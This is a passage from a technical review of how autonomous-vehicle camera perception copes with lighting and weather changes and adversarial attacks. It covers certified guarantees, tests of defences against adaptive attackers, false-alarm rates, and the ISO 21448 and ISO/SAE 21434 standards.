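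One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel could take. If a ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 could range from 0.3 to 0.7. The method passes these ranges through every layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is still above the highest possible score for any other, the guarantee holds. The ranges are usually much too wide, because the method also allows neighbouring pixels to change in opposite directions, which no change of brightness would cause. Dividing Θ into many small pieces makes the ranges tighter but means repeating the calculation for each piece.

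Fog is harder because its standard equation requires the distance to every surface in the image. A guarantee based on that equation also covers only fog that follows it, so it would not cover the glow around a street lamp.

Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues survey defences with guarantees against adversarial patches, which are a different problem from lighting and weather changes. One of these defences, PatchGuard, limits each part of the network to a small area of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of the results. This doesn't protect against fog or a change of daylight, which alter every pixel, and a shadow can cover much of a sign.

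A system that tracks objects can tolerate some wrong frames, which makes it easier to extend a guarantee to video, but this helps less when guarantees fail together. To keep a tracker from deleting an object when R is 5, at least one frame in every five must be guaranteed. If 60% of frames have a guarantee, independently of one another, only 1% of five-frame windows have none. But guarantees tend to fail together, for example while a sign is still small and far away. If they were fully correlated, 40% of windows would have none.

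The calculation for video also has to handle one θ shared by all the frames. Checking the frames together is more realistic than checking each one separately, but much more complicated. Separate checks are still valid, but they are pessimistic because they allow the brightness to jump at random between frames.

The biggest obstacle is that each guarantee covers only particular images. Researchers can spend hours calculating guarantees for recorded images, but the next drive produces new ones, and the car's steering affects what they show. A guarantee for the drive would require a new calculation about every 33 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues leave guarantees against natural disturbances to future work.

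### Attackers who know the defence, and real bad weather

An attacker who knows how a defence works can search for a disturbance that fools both the model and the defence. The table shows how five of the defences performed in such tests and how often they raised false alarms.

| Defence | Against an attacker who knows it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GhostBuster | Not tested | 1.5% of clean sign images |
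| AD² | Not tested | None, in simulation |
| Two cameras with voting | Attack success fell from 42.1% to 26.4% | Corrects answers instead of raising an alarm |
| PercepGuard | Caught 85.6% of attacks | Up to 5% |
| Combined appearance and movement | Corrected 72.4% of wrong labels | Threshold set to keep them below 5% |

PercepGuard's results depended heavily on how much of the scene the attacker could alter. When Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could light more than half of the picture, PercepGuard caught only 42% of attacks. A version that also used vehicle speeds caught 97%, but that figure comes from simulated driving and the 42% from real recordings, so the speed data may not explain the whole improvement. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers who knew about its defence needed disturbances 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking.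 With projected light, such an attack might be practical only in near darkness.

Few of the tests lasted long enough to show how well the defences handle persistent errors. GhostBuster ran on whole approaches of about eight seconds. AD² examined two frames at a time, and Joshi and colleagues used one-second clips.

A false alarm rate of 5% per object means, on average, one false alarm at any given time on a street with 20 tracked objects. The recordings behind the two 5% figures include some rain, but each figure is an average over a whole dataset, so the rate in bad weather could be much higher. In the rainy recording by Sabry and colleagues, the detector found the pedestrian so rarely that an alarm for objects that appear and disappear might have sounded for most of the recording.

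Such an alarm would correctly indicate that the camera had become unreliable, even though there was no attack. The camera's reliability matters more for safety than whether there was an attack, and it is also the focus of the US investigation into Tesla's software.

Joshi and colleagues propose that the car slow down when confidence falls, treat an uncertain stop sign as real, and enter a junction only after five consecutive confident readings of a green light. They haven't tested these rules on a car. The laser attack by Yan and colleagues kept a traffic light misread for more than 30 frames, so it could pass the five-frame rule if the readings were confident. Caution can also make a car too slow. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, an agent with a built-in safety controller generally lost less of its score under attack than the other agent, but with no attack it drove so hesitantly that it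 ran out of time after 74% of the route.

### Safety and security standards

Standards for road vehicles treat natural hazards and deliberate attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or algorithms aren't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A tree's shadow that hides a stop sign therefore falls under ISO 21448, while the same shadow cast deliberately is a matter for ISO/SAE 21434. Both standards mainly set out how a manufacturer should identify and manage risks, and neither specifies how many consecutive frames a perception system may get wrong.

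Joshi and colleagues compare their results with two targets for "Level 4" automation, in which a car drives itself within set limits without relying on a driver. Their targets are an attack success rate below 20% and a critical failure rate below 5%. They cite SAE J3016 for the second, but J3016 only defines the levels of automation and sets no error rates, so a system that met both targets would not have passed any official test.
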